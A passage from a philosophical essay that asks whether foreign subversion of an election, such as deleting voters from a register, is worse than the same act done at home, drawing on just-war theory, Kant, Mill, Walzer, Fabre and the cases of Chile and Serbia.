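Barry expands the tradition into seven tests and applies them to two American operations in Chile. In 1964 the CIA spent about $3 million, mostly to help the Christian Democrat Eduardo Frei defeat the socialist Salvador Allende. It paid for polling, voter registration and propaganda, and forged material that appeared to come from Allende's side. Frei won with 56 per cent of the vote. Barry thinks this operation broadly met the tests for going to war, because it had clear aims, high-level approval and a good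 chance of success, and ran alongside a large programme of open aid. He doubts whether the forgeries were necessary.

In 1970 Allende won a narrow plurality, and the Chilean Congress had to confirm the result. President Nixon ordered the CIA to help organise a military coup and to keep the plan from the State Department, the Defense Department and the American ambassador. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, put the chance of success at less than one in ten, and the agency's analysts had found no vital American interests in Chile. Chilean plotters then fatally shot General René Schneider, the Chief of Staff, who opposed a coup, while trying to kidnap him. According to Barry, the operation violated virtually all the just war guidelines.

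### Applying the tests to Southland

To make Northland's case as strong as possible, suppose that Southland's opposition has promised to let a hostile country place missiles near Northland's border. The middle column below summarizes Barry's questions.

| Test | Question | Northland's deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Does the operation meet an identifiable threat, and whom does it target? | The missiles would be a threat, but the operation targets 200,000 voters who have attacked nobody. |
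| Just intention | What will follow, and who will be better off? | Northland gains one term without missiles. Southland may get a government that its voters would have rejected. |
| Proper authority | Who has reviewed the plan, and does the legislature know? | Northland passes if its leaders and legislators approve. Southlanders have no say. |
| Last resort | What else has the government tried, and why must it act in secret? | Northland fails unless it has tried negotiation and open argument with Southland's voters. |
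| Probability of success | Do people with no stake in the plan expect it to work? | The race has to be close, and election staff have to miss the deletions. Discovery would probably help the opposition. |
| Proportionality | Are the methods necessary, and do they go beyond the adversary's? | Southland has not touched Northland's register, so Northland would be escalating. |
| Discrimination and control | How will the government protect innocent people and political institutions? | It cannot, because the plan works by harming both. |

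Northland might be able to give better answers to several of these questions by consulting its legislature, exhausting its diplomatic options and choosing an election that it expects to be close. Discrimination is much harder to satisfy because of the principle of double effect, which Barry takes from the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. Under this principle, a government may sometimes cause harm to innocent people that it foresees but does not intend, as long as the good result does not come about through the harm. Bombing a weapons factory destroys it whether or not anyone nearby is hurt, but Northland gains its security only because 200,000 people lose their votes.

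A defender of the operation could say that losing a vote is a far smaller harm than losing a life, so a strict rule meant for bombing should not apply here. This is somewhat plausible, but the defender can then no longer claim that the operation spares the innocent, only that Northland's need is large enough to justify harming them deliberately.

Barry does not rule out election rigging altogether. He ranks covert methods by four levels of ethical concern and puts rigging at the second, "significant concern", as less serious than deceptive information, non-lethal sabotage and economic disruption. He does not explain this order, which oddly implies that lying to voters is more troubling than falsifying their votes. Deleting entries from a register could also count as sabotage, which would move Northland's operation up a level. None of the methods he lists for the 1964 operation in Chile, which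 he mostly defends, removed voters from the rolls or altered the count.

Barry also endorses a proposal that governments should use covert action only to support a policy they have stated publicly. If a government cannot debate its aims in public, he considers that grounds for rejecting the operation. Northland could announce that it will oppose missiles on its border, but it would find it much harder to announce that Southlanders may elect only governments it approves of.

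### The combined case

The arguments from office and from danger are stronger when combined. Officials are entrusted with their citizens' safety, and no authority above the state will protect those citizens if the officials fail. An official who respects every foreign claim, whatever the consequences, therefore makes citizens suffer for the official's scruples. So when a grave threat leaves no other defence, the official may override the claims of foreign voters.

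This reasoning does not carry over easily to the home version. Suppose Northland's own opposition wants to invite the missiles. The officials may think this foolish, but they act on behalf of Northland's voters, as a lawyer acts for a client, and a lawyer may not forge a client's signature even to prevent a terrible mistake. The officials do not act on behalf of Southland's voters. The combined case thus gives a reason to treat the two deletions differently without assuming that foreigners count for less.

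A defender of this view must still show that Northland's citizens have a right that their officials could exercise here. People may defend themselves against an attacker, and perhaps against someone who knowingly helps one. It is much less clear that they may take something from a bystander whose lawful choice might later make an attack easier. The officials' role also does not settle whether Southland's voters lose their protection by voting for a dangerous policy. Finally, the defender must show that citizens can authorise acts that their government keeps secret from them.

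The danger must also be specific. Insecurity between states never goes away, so if it were enough to justify interference, any government could rig any neighbour's election at any time. Southland's officials also act for their own citizens and must protect them, so they could cite the same insecurity to justify deleting voters from Northland's register. A defender needs to explain why a general permission to interfere would make Northlanders safer when it would also let other governments tamper with their register.

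Even if the combined case meets all these demands, it excuses subversion only in emergencies. If Northland deletes voters from Southland's rolls to win a better trade deal, its officials can cite their duty to serve Northlanders, but no danger that would make deleting voters an acceptable way to fulfill it.

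## The view that outside interference is a separate wrong, and sometimes a worse one

Statists expect less of Northland because a border separates it from Southland, but in an older tradition that border is a reason for Northland to stay out of Southland's politics. On this view, only a country's own people may settle its political struggles, even if those struggles end in a coup, and an outsider who settles them commits a wrong that no compatriot could commit.

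### Kant and Mill on staying out

Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) begins with six articles meant to make lasting peace possible, and the fifth forbids any state to interfere by force with another's constitution or government. Kant thinks of a state as a society that no one else may command or dispose of. He says a badly governed country's bad example does its neighbours no harm and should serve as a warning. He allows an outsider to help one side only if a country has split into two parts that each claim the whole, because there is then no longer a state to interfere with. Until then, outsiders who step in violate the rights of a people struggling with its own troubles and make every other state's independence less secure.

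Northland uses no force when it deletes entries from a register, so the fifth article does not obviously apply. The sixth comes closer, because it forbids methods that would destroy trust between enemies once a war is over, including inciting treason. Kant objects even to spies, because states that use them in war will go on using them in peace. Northland is not at war, so it cannot even use war as an excuse.

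Mill argues in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) that, as a general rule, a free country may not help another people fight its own government if the rulers are native. He thinks the only good test of a people's readiness for free institutions is whether enough of them will face hardship and danger to get them. He also thinks the struggle teaches them to value their freedom, and that if foreigners win it for them, they will soon lose it to a general or a group of conspirators.

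Mill's answer changes if the rulers depend on foreign support, because outside help then restores a balance that another outsider has upset. He thought England could honourably have threatened to side with the Hungarians when Russia helped Austria crush their revolt in 1849.

This is mostly a prediction about which freedoms last. It gives outsiders a reason not to liberate people, but it doesn't show that a foreign coup is worse than a domestic one, and Southlanders already have free institutions. Mill's definition of foreign rule is more useful, since it includes any government that maintains itself by foreign support. Southland's government stays in office because of Northland's deletions, so by this definition Southlanders are living under a foreign yoke without knowing it. That is a harsh description of ministers who know nothing about the operation, but it partly fits the voters' position.

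Mill applied his rule only to "civilized" peoples such as those of Christian Europe. He thought "barbarians" had no rights as a nation, except to treatment that would prepare them to become one. Anyone who relies on his argument today has to drop this exclusion. The exclusion also fits badly with the rest of his essay, because if Hungarians learn to value freedom by fighting for it, it is hard to see why other peoples should learn to value it from foreign administrators.

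International law expresses this tradition in the principle of non-intervention. The law professor Chimène Keitner discusses the principle in *Protecting election integrity by prohibiting deception and disenfranchisement* (2020), a commentary for CERL, a law and ethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She notes that a 1965 UN resolution lists subversion among the violations of the UN Charter. She also quotes Brian Egan, who said in 2016, as the US State Department's legal adviser, that a cyber operation that manipulates another country's election results would clearly violate the principle.

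### Can a coup leave self-determination intact?

The tradition distinguishes self-government from self-determination, and one can be violated without the other. Colonels who seize power in Southland without foreign help violate its self-government but perhaps not its self-determination. If Northland's agents put the same colonels in power, the agents violate both.

McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, explains how this could be so. A group might be self-determining because it has its own state, because it controls the essential parts of its collective life from within, or because all its members can take part in governing. McMahan thinks the second, which he calls internal control, is the core of self-determination and the main thing a people has a right to. This right does not obviously include a right to democracy, but it does forbid outsiders to replace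 a democracy that the people have set up for themselves. McMahan also counts covert manipulation as intervention, including secretly bribing another state's officials, so avoiding threats and violence does not clear Northland of intervening.

Many people share the attitude behind this result. McMahan cites Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians*, in which a committed opponent of the Haitian dictator François Duvalier suspects that he would fight for Duvalier if the American Marines came, because "at least he's Haitian." But McMahan adds, following the philosopher Christopher Morris, that this attitude is fairly new. Until the twentieth century most peoples, Europeans included, normally had foreign rulers, and most seem to have preferred a just foreigner to an unjust native.

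It is also doubtful that the colonels leave Southland's self-determination intact. McMahan points out that a state can act for one section of its citizens while systematically subordinating another, which is then not self-determining. He finds it absurd to describe a government that wrongs some of its citizens as a single self harming itself. The same reasoning applies to the colonels, a few Southlanders who have taken a decision away from all the others. "Southland decided" is true only in the sense that some people in Southland decided. On Patten's democratic conception, self-determination requires institutions through which people can shape their own affairs, so the coup plainly violates it too.

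Even if we accept the unusual result, it doesn't follow that the foreign act is worse, because two wrongs together can be less serious than a single graver one. In the paired case, both sets of voters lose the same thing. The foreign version adds an outsider's intrusion, and the home version adds a betrayal by officials who should serve the voters they delete, so we can't rank the two acts by counting wrongs.

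The argument works better for a king whom the population accepts. Overthrowing him does not deprive the country of self-government, so the main difference between a foreign plot and a coup by his own officers is that the plot takes away the country's self-determination. That makes the plot worse, unless the officers' disloyalty is just as serious a wrong.

### The presumed fit

Michael Walzer developed the tradition's most influential modern defence in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Several critics, including Beitz and the legal philosopher David Luban, complained that it protected tyrants. Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) answers them.

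Walzer starts from the premise that foreigners have no direct experience of another country's conflicts, its loyalties and resentments, or the historical choices behind its institutions. So they must presume a certain "fit" between the people and their government, and that the state is not just a gang ruling in its own interest. A government can fit its people without being democratic. An authoritarian regime can grow out of a widely shared religion or way of life, and its subjects may defend it against an invader even if a philosopher could show that it has no claim on their obedience.

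A government can therefore be illegitimate at home while foreign officials have to treat it as legitimate. Its citizens are free to rebel or not. They may think a revolt would fail, or still feel some loyalty to their leaders. A foreign army that overthrows the government for them overrides their judgement. Walzer allows exceptions where the lack of fit is obvious: when a distinct community is fighting for independence, and when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its own people. He also lets outsiders intervene in a civil war to balance an earlier intervention on the other side.

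The revolution in Nicaragua illustrates what interference can destroy. The Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign against the Somoza government in the autumn of 1978 and won a second in the summer of 1979. Between the two campaigns they broadened their alliance, which required them to commit fairly explicitly to the kind of regime they would set up. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, this bargaining would have stopped, and the intervening state would have designed the new regime with whichever faction it favoured.

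Walzer was writing mainly about war, but he says his argument rules out any outside determination of a country's constitutional arrangements, though not every use of diplomatic or economic pressure. To show that such interference can be wrong without bloodshed, he imagines Algeria as a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in local culture. Sweden has a chemical that, added to Algeria's water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. Nobody would get hurt or feel any loss, and Algerians would then build a state that respected their rights. Walzer is still certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because the religion and politics it would wipe out have a value for Algerians that foreigners may not override.

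Most readers will agree about the chemical, but perhaps for a different reason: it alters people's minds without their consent. An Algerian scientist who put it in the water would be doing something just as terrible. The example shows that a covert, bloodless operation can be gravely wrong, but not that it matters who carries it out.

Ignorance also doesn't explain what is wrong with Northland's deletions. Northland's agents have read the polls, and they choose those 200,000 people because they know how those people would vote. If foreigners should stay out only because they cannot tell what a people wants, a foreign government with good polling might be entitled to step in. Walzer also needs to claim that the choice belongs to Southlanders, however well outsiders understand what Southlanders want.

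His discussion of civil wars comes closer to showing why a local struggle might deserve more respect than a foreign intervention. Soldiers and police officers, he argues, come from local families and villages, and they will not fight for long for a regime that has no social support. A foreign army's strength depends on the politics of its own country, not on the people whose future it decides. McMahan replies that local strength can be just as arbitrary. Bosnia's Serbs, for example, were a minority, but they had access to weapons that the Serb-dominated Yugoslav territorial army had left behind.

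Walzer's contrast is weaker still for electoral fraud. Winning a long war may show that many people support a home-grown regime, but secretly deleting voters from the register doesn't show that a government has such support. A government tampers with the vote because it doubts that it has enough.

Walzer's rule is about what foreigners may do when a country has a bad government. He opposes domestic tyranny and thinks its subjects may rebel. Someone can accept all of this and still believe that the colonels' coup is as wrong as anything Northland could do to Southland. It would take a separate argument to show that the outsider's lack of standing makes the act itself worse.

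### The critics' replies

Luban doubts that a government's standing abroad can differ from its standing at home. According to Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, Luban thinks both depend on whether the people consent to be governed. Foreigners can sometimes see clearly that the people do not consent, as Luban thinks they could in Nicaragua in 1978. As long as the harm is not disproportionate, he would permit military intervention to protect "socially basic" rights, which people need in order to enjoy any others. These rights include security against killing and torture, and enough food, clean water and shelter to live on.

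Beitz had attacked the idea that states are fairly self-contained and that peoples work out their own politics within them. He thought this was plainly false because countries now depend so heavily on one another.

Walzer answers Beitz with the examples of Cuba after 1960 and Iran at the end of the 1970s. Internal upheavals dramatically changed the course of both countries, and no decision made abroad, short of an invasion, could have done as much. He answers Luban by asking who would decide. A permission to enforce other people's rights is in practice a permission for the officials of foreign states, and Walzer sees no reason why they should have that authority. He thinks people can enforce rights only within political communities that have come to recognise them, and no such community of all humanity exists yet.

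Both critics responded later that year. In *Nonintervention and Communal Integrity* (1980), Beitz questions whether a community's integrity matters as much morally as Walzer claims. Walzer had said that intervention deprives people of participation in developing their own community. But a repressive government may already have excluded most of them, in which case it is unclear what more they would lose.

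In *The Romance of the Nation State*, Luban calls the unified nation-state a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. A peasant whom the army has driven off the land may not see the regime as the expression of a shared way of life. Luban objects that, under Walzer's presumption, outsiders must treat the regime as if it were.

Beitz returned to the dispute decades later in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009), which notes that Walzer uses "fit" in several ways: as something outsiders must presume, as the standard of legitimacy itself, and as a fact that can hold even when a state is objectively illegitimate. Many dictatorships lack fit if it requires the government to really represent its people, but have it if it requires only that the government has local roots and some people would fight for it. It is much less clear why anyone should respect fit in this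 weaker sense.

Walzer later became more open to intervention. In 1980 he claimed that rights need a political community to enforce them, although he always made an exception for massacres. According to Beitz, Walzer suggested in 2004 that humanitarian intervention might be the first example of people enforcing human rights globally.

I think the critics have the stronger argument about tyrannies. A regime's survival is poor evidence that its people accept it, and its victims are not willing participants just because they share a culture with their rulers. But Walzer's question about authority remains, because showing that a government has no right to rule does not show that another government has a right to replace it.

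That question is easier to answer for Southland, which holds free elections and does not murder or starve its citizens. Luban permits interference only where basic rights are violated, and Beitz only in unjust states, so neither would permit the deletions. Both sides therefore agree that Northland acts wrongly, but for different reasons. For Beitz, Northland damages institutions that serve Southland's members, as a local usurper would. For Walzer, it also makes a decision that it had no right to make.

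McMahan raises a further problem for Walzer's explanation, which works only if there is a single people for Northland to wrong. He imagines a country where two communities are fighting for control. The Alphas want to assimilate the Betas or make them second-class citizens, while the Betas would respect the Alphas' culture. The two groups do not see themselves as one people, so McMahan thinks self-determination for the whole population matters less than self-determination for each group. An intervention that helped the Betas might even promote self-determination. If Southland were divided like this, it would be hard to say whose collective choice Northland had usurped. The deleted voters would still have their own complaints, but the cosmopolitan view already recognises those.

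### When foreigners govern well

Beitz's explanation of colonial rule left doubt about what is wrong with rule by a fair-minded foreign governor. Two recent accounts offer explanations meant to avoid romanticising nations.

Lea Ypi argues in *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) that members of a political association should have equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. Colonisers deny such terms to the people they rule, starting when they impose the association without those people's agreement. Governing well afterwards does not remove the wrong. Ypi's argument does not require showing that the colonised are a nation or have a special right to their territory.

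On Ypi's account, colonialism belongs to a wider class of wrongs that includes domestic dictatorship, since a native dictator also denies people equal terms. The argument explains why even benevolent foreign rule is wrong, but it does not imply that foreign rule is always worse than domestic tyranny. If anything, it supports the cosmopolitan claim that the two are wrong for similar reasons.

Anna Stilz gives more weight to who rules. In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), she compares three explanations of why colonial powers had to leave: they governed unjustly, they denied their subjects democratic representation, or their subjects could not affirm the political institutions as a joint undertaking of their own. She prefers the third. Suppose that Northland annexed Southland, governed it fairly, and gave every Southlander a vote in a common parliament. Under the first two explanations,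 Southlanders would have little to object to except the annexation itself. The third explains why they might keep objecting for as long as Northland held them in a union they had never wanted to join.

Both accounts apply most naturally to lasting rule, whereas the deletions affect a single term and Northland does not go on to govern Southland itself. The accounts still partly apply to a single rigged election. Northland makes a decision for Southlanders on terms that are not reciprocal, since Southlanders have no vote in Northland and no say in the operation. On Ypi's account, that looks like a brief, one-sided imposition rather than a colonial association. If Northland did it at every election, Southlanders would be living under a hidden form of foreign rule, even if every minister was a Southlander.

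Secrecy complicates Stilz's account, because Southlanders don't know about the deletions and so continue to affirm their institutions. On a better reading, people have an interest in their institutions really being their joint undertaking, as well as in believing that they are. If only their feelings about their government mattered, a well-hidden fraud would not wrong them until somebody discovered it, which is hard to believe. Northland therefore wrongs Southlanders as soon as it passes off its own decision as theirs. But this is a much smaller wrong than colonial rule, because Northland falsifies one decision, while Southlanders' constitution, courts and press remain their own work.

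Northland's voters could make nearly the same complaint about the home version, because they too affirm a result they did not produce. The remaining difference is that Northland's officials belong to the undertaking they cheat in at home but have no part in the one they take over in Southland. This gives Southlanders a complaint that Northlanders lack, but it is hard to see why it should outweigh the betrayal that only Northland's voters suffer. It would weigh more if Northland installed a client government and kept it in power for decades, because Southlanders would then lose control of the whole undertaking rather than a single result.

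## The view that it depends on what the vote would do

Fabre starts with what voters are choosing, which Walzer and his critics discuss much less than who may settle a country's politics. In *The Case for Foreign Electoral Subversion*, she argues that a vote to violate other people's rights on a large scale has no claim to protection, so a foreign government that thwarts it may do the voter no wrong.

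### Fabre's argument

Fabre considers only cases in which a state interferes nonviolently in a nationwide election to prevent or end large-scale human rights violations. She starts from the cosmopolitan premise that people owe everyone equally the freedoms and resources needed for a minimally flourishing life, though people's institutions affect how they carry out those duties.

An outsider can subvert an election at three points:

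- The voters. The outsider can threaten them with penalties for choosing the wrong candidate or, like Northland, remove them from the rolls.
- The candidates. The outsider can fund one of them, or hack the other's party, leak damaging truths and spread lies.
- The voting procedure. The outsider can alter the counting software so that the loser wins.

Fabre accepts that all of this looks deeply worrying, because it makes elections less free or less fair. But she thinks people have democratic rights only to the extent that exercising those rights makes them more likely to respect and promote human rights, including those of distant strangers. In her view, even if people sometimes have a right to do wrong, that right does not include authorising mass violations of human rights. Voters who use their votes for that purpose forfeit them, much as a person who wrongfully tries to kill someone forfeits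 the right not to be killed in self-defence.

Fabre's example is a country called Blue, whose elected president, Jones, has invaded the eastern province of a neighbour, Intervener. Jones is running for re-election and would continue the war, while the challenger, Smith, would negotiate. Fabre thinks that Intervener has a justification for campaigning among Blue's voters, threatening to escalate the conflict, and paying for Smith's campaign. "More controversially still", she thinks it also has a justification for tampering with the vote.

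Fabre extends the argument to a case in which Jones has not yet attacked anyone but promises to. Suppose I announce that I will assault Albert as soon as I can find a baseball bat, and Bob, who has heard me, offers me his. If you stop Bob, he cannot complain, even though I might never have carried out the threat. She thinks people who would vote for Jones despite such a platform are in Bob's position.

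### What her replies concede

Fabre answers three objections, all of which arise because elections are messier than a fight between two people.

One objection is that candidates lie to voters. In 1964 many Americans voted for Lyndon Johnson because he said he sought "no wider war" in Vietnam, while his administration was preparing to escalate. If escalation was wrong, these voters did not knowingly authorise it. Fabre replies that we may stop a pedestrian who is about to knock an innocent person to the ground, even if the pedestrian has no idea of the danger. She adds that misled voters who would have rejected the candidate if they had known the truth should welcome the subversion, while those who would have voted for him anyway have forfeited their rights.

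This does not work well for people whose names disappear from a register. A voter who would have turned against Johnson needs the truth and a ballot, and deleting their name gives them neither. A voter who would have backed an unjust war, had they known about it, has not knowingly backed one, and people do not normally lose rights because of what they would have done in other circumstances. The pedestrian example is more convincing, but it isn't an example of forfeiture, because the pedestrian has done nothing to lose the right to walk down the street. Someone else's safety outweighs that right.

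A candidate might also promise an atrocity to please hawkish supporters without meaning to carry it out. Fabre compares these supporters to a gunman who fires at you intending to kill, when neither of you knows that the gun is loaded with blanks. You do not wrong the gunman by shooting back. The comparison seems right for voters who want the atrocity. But their intentions count against them even though they cause no harm, while the misled voters were liable for harm they would cause unintentionally. If either intending harm or causing it is enough, a great many voters risk losing their protection.

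The last objection concerns voters with mixed reasons. Jones might continue the war but also carry out badly needed social reforms, while Smith would make peace but cut welfare to pay for tax cuts for the rich. Some people would vote for Jones reluctantly, for the sake of the reforms. Fabre concedes that subversion may infringe their rights, but thinks it can still be justified, as a just war can be even though it kills innocent bystanders.

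The comparison with bystanders is doubtful. In a just war, bystanders' deaths are supposed to be a side effect, whereas Intervener's plan works because the reluctant voters' ballots do not count. Under the principle of double effect, which Barry applied to covert action, harm used as a means is much harder to defend than harm that is a side effect. Fabre could again reply that a lost vote matters less than a lost life, but then the justification would be that the lives outweigh the votes, and it would not depend on forfeiture.

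### One vote among millions

Even a voter who enthusiastically supports Jones's war is not much like a gunman, because the gunman's victim would live if the gunman stayed at home, while Jones would almost certainly get the same result without that one vote.

A vote can still be wrong without being decisive. According to Bet On It's *When Is It Wrong To Vote?*, the philosopher Jason Brennan holds that people have no duty to vote, but that those who vote owe it to others to be adequately informed, rational, unbiased and just. A vote for an unjust war fails that standard. But people do many wrong things without forfeiting a right, so Fabre needs to explain why this wrong is different.

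She could argue that the loss is proportionate to the wrong. A gunman can forfeit his life because he threatens someone else's. A voter who makes a tiny contribution to a grave wrong loses only one vote in one election. This seems reasonable for committed supporters of the war, at least if an equal vote is only a small share of power. If it is also a mark of equal standing among citizens, as the cosmopolitan section suggested, the voter loses more than that share.

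This answer does not apply to people who would have voted the other way. In one version of the Northland case, Southland's opposition has promised to invade a third country. If Northland's predictions about the 200,000 voters are right nine times in ten, then 20,000 of the people it deletes would have voted against the invasion. They have forfeited nothing, and deleting them works against Northland's purpose. Northland cannot find out who they are, because the ballot is secret.

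Timing is also a problem. Bob was already handing over the bat, but Northland deletes the names weeks before the election, when supporters of the opposition can still change their minds. That is more like locking Bob in his house because he is the sort of person who would lend a bat.

These problems affect Fabre's methods unequally. If Intervener makes its case to Blue's voters or helps Smith campaign, Jones's supporters can still vote for him, and so can anyone whom Intervener has misjudged. Forfeiture is most needed to justify deletions and false counts, but in those cases it is hardest to identify the people who are supposed to have forfeited something.

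### Who judges?

Fabre tells her readers what Jones will do, but governments have to guess what people will do. Leveringhaus (2021), in *Beyond Military Humanitarian Intervention*, gives the example of South Africa's first election after apartheid, in 1994. The youth wing of the African National Congress was radical, and Nelson Mandela's estranged wife, Winnie, was less tolerant of white South Africans than he was. A foreign government might have feared that such people would capture the new government and violate the rights of white South Africans, for instance by seizing their property. It could then have cited this danger as a reason to keep Nelson Mandela out of office, a suggestion that Leveringhaus calls ludicrous.

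Fabre would presumably agree, since a possible future struggle within a party is very different from a platform of mass violations. The example therefore does not refute her principle, but it shows how easily a frightened or self-interested government could persuade itself that the principle applied. Her reply about the bluffing candidate makes this more worrying, because it allows Intervener to act on a threat that only appears real. Intervener is also a party to the dispute, and Beitz doubted that governments could be trusted to judge such cases impartially.

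Leveringhaus also argues that forfeiture shows, at most, that voters cannot complain about the interference itself. It doesn't settle which methods the intervener may use, including whether it may lie to them or pretend to be somebody else. The laws and ethics of war include rules about conduct, but no comparable rules exist for hacking an election. Leveringhaus would rather see foreign governments help an unstable democracy protect its election systems, or give local activists the technology to answer authoritarian propaganda, both of which leave everyone's vote intact.

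International law is stricter than Fabre about the most invasive methods. According to Reimann, it never permits a foreign state to manipulate voting procedures, whatever the political conditions in the target state. One could defend this ban as a sensible rule even if Fabre is right about some cases, because governments allowed to rig elections only for good reasons would often believe their reasons were good when they weren't.

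Fabre claims only that subversion is pro tanto justified, and only as a proportionate response. She warns that disinformation and tampering with electoral rolls might create enough distrust to undermine democracy altogether. In the long run, that could be worse than targeted sanctions or even a very quick war. An intervener with good reason to expect such harm must choose another method. How often interventions have these effects is an empirical question.

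### The same act by insiders

Suppose the forfeiture argument succeeds despite these difficulties. If Jones's supporters have no right to authorise the war, it is hard to see why only foreigners may stop them. Fabre accepts in a footnote that her rationale "also supports internal subversion" by citizens of Blue who tamper with their own country's election.

Brennan had already defended a milder form of internal subversion. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Duty to Lie to Stupid Voters* (2014) outlines his argument that politicians may sometimes lie to voters. He says the duty to tell the truth is only presumptive and gives way when a murderer comes to the door looking for the friends you are hiding. His chapter in Crookston, Killoren and Trerise's *Ethics in Politics* is titled "Murderers at the Ballot Box". Brennan's argument and Fabre's both depend on what the voters would do to other people,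 not on anyone's nationality.

One could resist the conclusion by saying that an aggressor loses protection only against its victim. Intervener could then rig Blue's election to defend itself, but Blue's own citizens could not, because nobody is attacking them. Fabre can't accept this restriction, because her argument also allows outsiders who are in no danger to help when a government persecutes part of its own population. If outsiders may defend a victim, the aggressor's own citizens may too.

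Whether other methods are available matters more. Blue's citizens may be able to go to court, campaign, strike or refuse to serve in Jones's army, and tampering is unnecessary if any of these would stop the war. Intervener has fewer options. But a repressive government can prevent its own citizens from doing any of these things while a foreign state is still free to impose sanctions. So tampering will sometimes be easier to justify for the outsider and sometimes for the insider.

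Public office is a better candidate. If an election official in Blue deletes the names of Jones's supporters from the register, the official breaches a duty to look after it on behalf of everyone in Blue, including people who oppose the war and want an honest election. That is true even if Jones's supporters have forfeited their claim. A foreign agent never had that duty, and neither did a private citizen of Blue who hacks the register. It is also dangerous to let a government decide that its opponents' supporters have lost the right to vote, since the government would stay in power as a result.

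The home version of the deletions might therefore still be wrong where forfeiture excused the foreign version, but the difference would be due to office and self-interest, not nationality. In the original Northland case, where nobody has promised an atrocity, Fabre's argument excuses neither version.

### Foreign voices

The law professor Ilya Somin reaches a similar conclusion without relying on forfeiture. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Electoral Interference*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that an idea's origin has no bearing on whether it is true. He imagines Ruritania about to vote on introducing slavery. Neighbouring Freedonia pays for a publicity campaign that changes enough minds to defeat the proposal. Somin thinks Freedonia deserves praise. Democracies usually stay neutral in one another's elections, and he thinks the best reason is prudence, because a party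 they opposed might win and bear a grudge.

Somin condemns Russia's interference in the 2016 American election because it involved hacking and deception in the service of an authoritarian regime. He says Americans who did the same things for the same purpose would deserve equal condemnation. He would even allow lying if it were the only way to keep Ruritania from adopting slavery, and he thinks it would not matter whether the liars were Ruritanians or foreigners.

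In his reply, *Foreign Interference in Elections*, on Outside the Beltway, the blogger James Joyner agrees that the "pure morality" of a hack is the same whoever carries it out. But he thinks a foreign government that hacks an American political party also violates national sovereignty, which he calls arguably an act of war and morally no different from an armed invasion. Somin answers that the interference was wrong and often illegal, but not equivalent to an armed attack.

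Somin is surely right to reject the comparison with an invasion, since no one used armed force. But that doesn't show that sovereignty is irrelevant. Hacking is wrong whoever does it, and a foreign hack may still be wrong in a further way. Even someone who thinks foreign control is a distinct wrong can approve of the Freedonian campaign, because it leaves the decision to Ruritania's voters.

Bengtson and Timmer (2026), in *Politics and Foreign Donations*, look for such a further wrong more systematically. They compare two billionaires from the same country: Bob, who donates to a campaign at home, and Betsy, who donates to one abroad. They argue that each has one vote too many, in reply to the suggestion that Bob takes more than his fair share of influence while Betsy takes a say where she should have none. They also point out that a Copenhagen resident who donates to a municipal election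 campaign in Aarhus has no vote there either, yet nobody would call that a foreign donation. They conclude that if foreign donations are wrong, they are wrong for the same reasons as domestic ones.

They set aside interference by states, however, and the comparison with Bob and Betsy is less helpful there. A billionaire who donates abroad is one person with too much influence, whereas a government that interferes abroad has an intelligence service to help it, and the people it affects cannot vote it out.

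MacIntosh, in *Protecting Democracy by Commingling Polities*, goes further than any of them and doubts that nations have a right to self-determination at all. He asks why any country should be entitled to make decisions that harm others without listening to them. American elections affect people all over the world who have no formal say, and he thinks this is the main reason foreign governments try to subvert them. He suggests inviting foreign leaders to question presidential candidates in debates. More radically, he suggests that foreign embassies could form an "International College" with a small weight alongside the Electoral College in choosing the president. He expects that governments would have less reason to interfere if they got a proper hearing.

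MacIntosh does not think secrecy always makes influence wrong. Suppose Vladimir Putin had an excellent argument for a project that would benefit both Russia and the United States, but Americans were too prejudiced to consider it if they knew it came from him. An anonymous advertisement might then help them judge the argument on its merits. But Putin would have to decide which facts about a message American voters are too biased to be told.

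Even if MacIntosh is right that outsiders deserve a say, it would be one say among many. Northland might fairly complain that Southland's elections affect Northlanders who cannot vote in them, and that could justify a speech, an advertisement or perhaps a small formal vote. Deleting 200,000 Southlanders from the voter rolls is different, because it silences other people who also have a stake in the result. MacIntosh himself accepts that countries will still need coercive measures against subversion, at least in the short term.

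### Serbia in 2000

So far the targets have been voters in a working democracy. Milošević's Serbia held elections, but he repressed his opponents, and an international tribunal had indicted him for crimes against humanity. Fabre concludes that his supporters had no right to return him to power, and that his opponents were pro tanto justified in seeking foreign help.

Milosevic's opponents in Serbia received a good deal of American help. The New York Times Magazine (2000) reported that the US Agency for International Development had $25 million for this purpose that year. Several hundred thousand dollars went directly to Otpor, a student resistance movement, for materials such as T-shirts and stickers. Otpor's leaders hinted at covert aid as well, and the US government declined to comment. The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Balkan strongman was toppled* reports that Congress approved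 $100 million in assistance for forces opposed to the regime.

As the Carnegie Endowment (2001) recounts, Milošević lost to Vojislav Koštunica in the first round on 24 September, denied the result, and gave way on 5 October amid enormous protests. It is hard to say how much the West contributed to this. Students had founded Otpor two years earlier, when the regime seemed firmly entrenched, and the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Otpor and the Struggle for Democracy in Serbia* (2016) credits the movement with inspiring the mass mobilisation that drove him out. Interviews by two *Washington Post* reporters with more than 30 well-placed people pointed to a combination of causes, according to RFE/RL's *The Undoing of Milosevic* (2000). But one opposition figure told *The Christian Science Monitor* that the opposition could not win until the West stopped negotiating with Milošević,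 whom it had treated as a guarantor of peace in the region.

The American help does not seem to have overridden anyone's self-government, even that of the people who voted for Milošević. They cast their ballots and lost, and none of the known help took away their votes. Milošević did try to override the voters, by refusing to accept the result. His supporters could complain that foreign money gave the other side an unfair advantage, which would be a serious complaint in a fair contest. But Milošević had already used the security forces against his opponents, so the help partly made up for an advantage he should never have had.

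So the Serbian case can be defended without forfeiture. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Reimann quotes, allowed foreign powers to help an oppressed people who had risen against a tyrant and asked for aid. He did not allow them to call on subjects to revolt while they still obeyed their ruler. Serbia fits the permission reasonably well. Walzer, who wanted peoples to win their own struggles, might still worry that foreign money changes which groups lead a movement and what they promise one another. That is a reason for donors to be careful, but hardly a reason to deny the opposition help when the ruler is beating them up.

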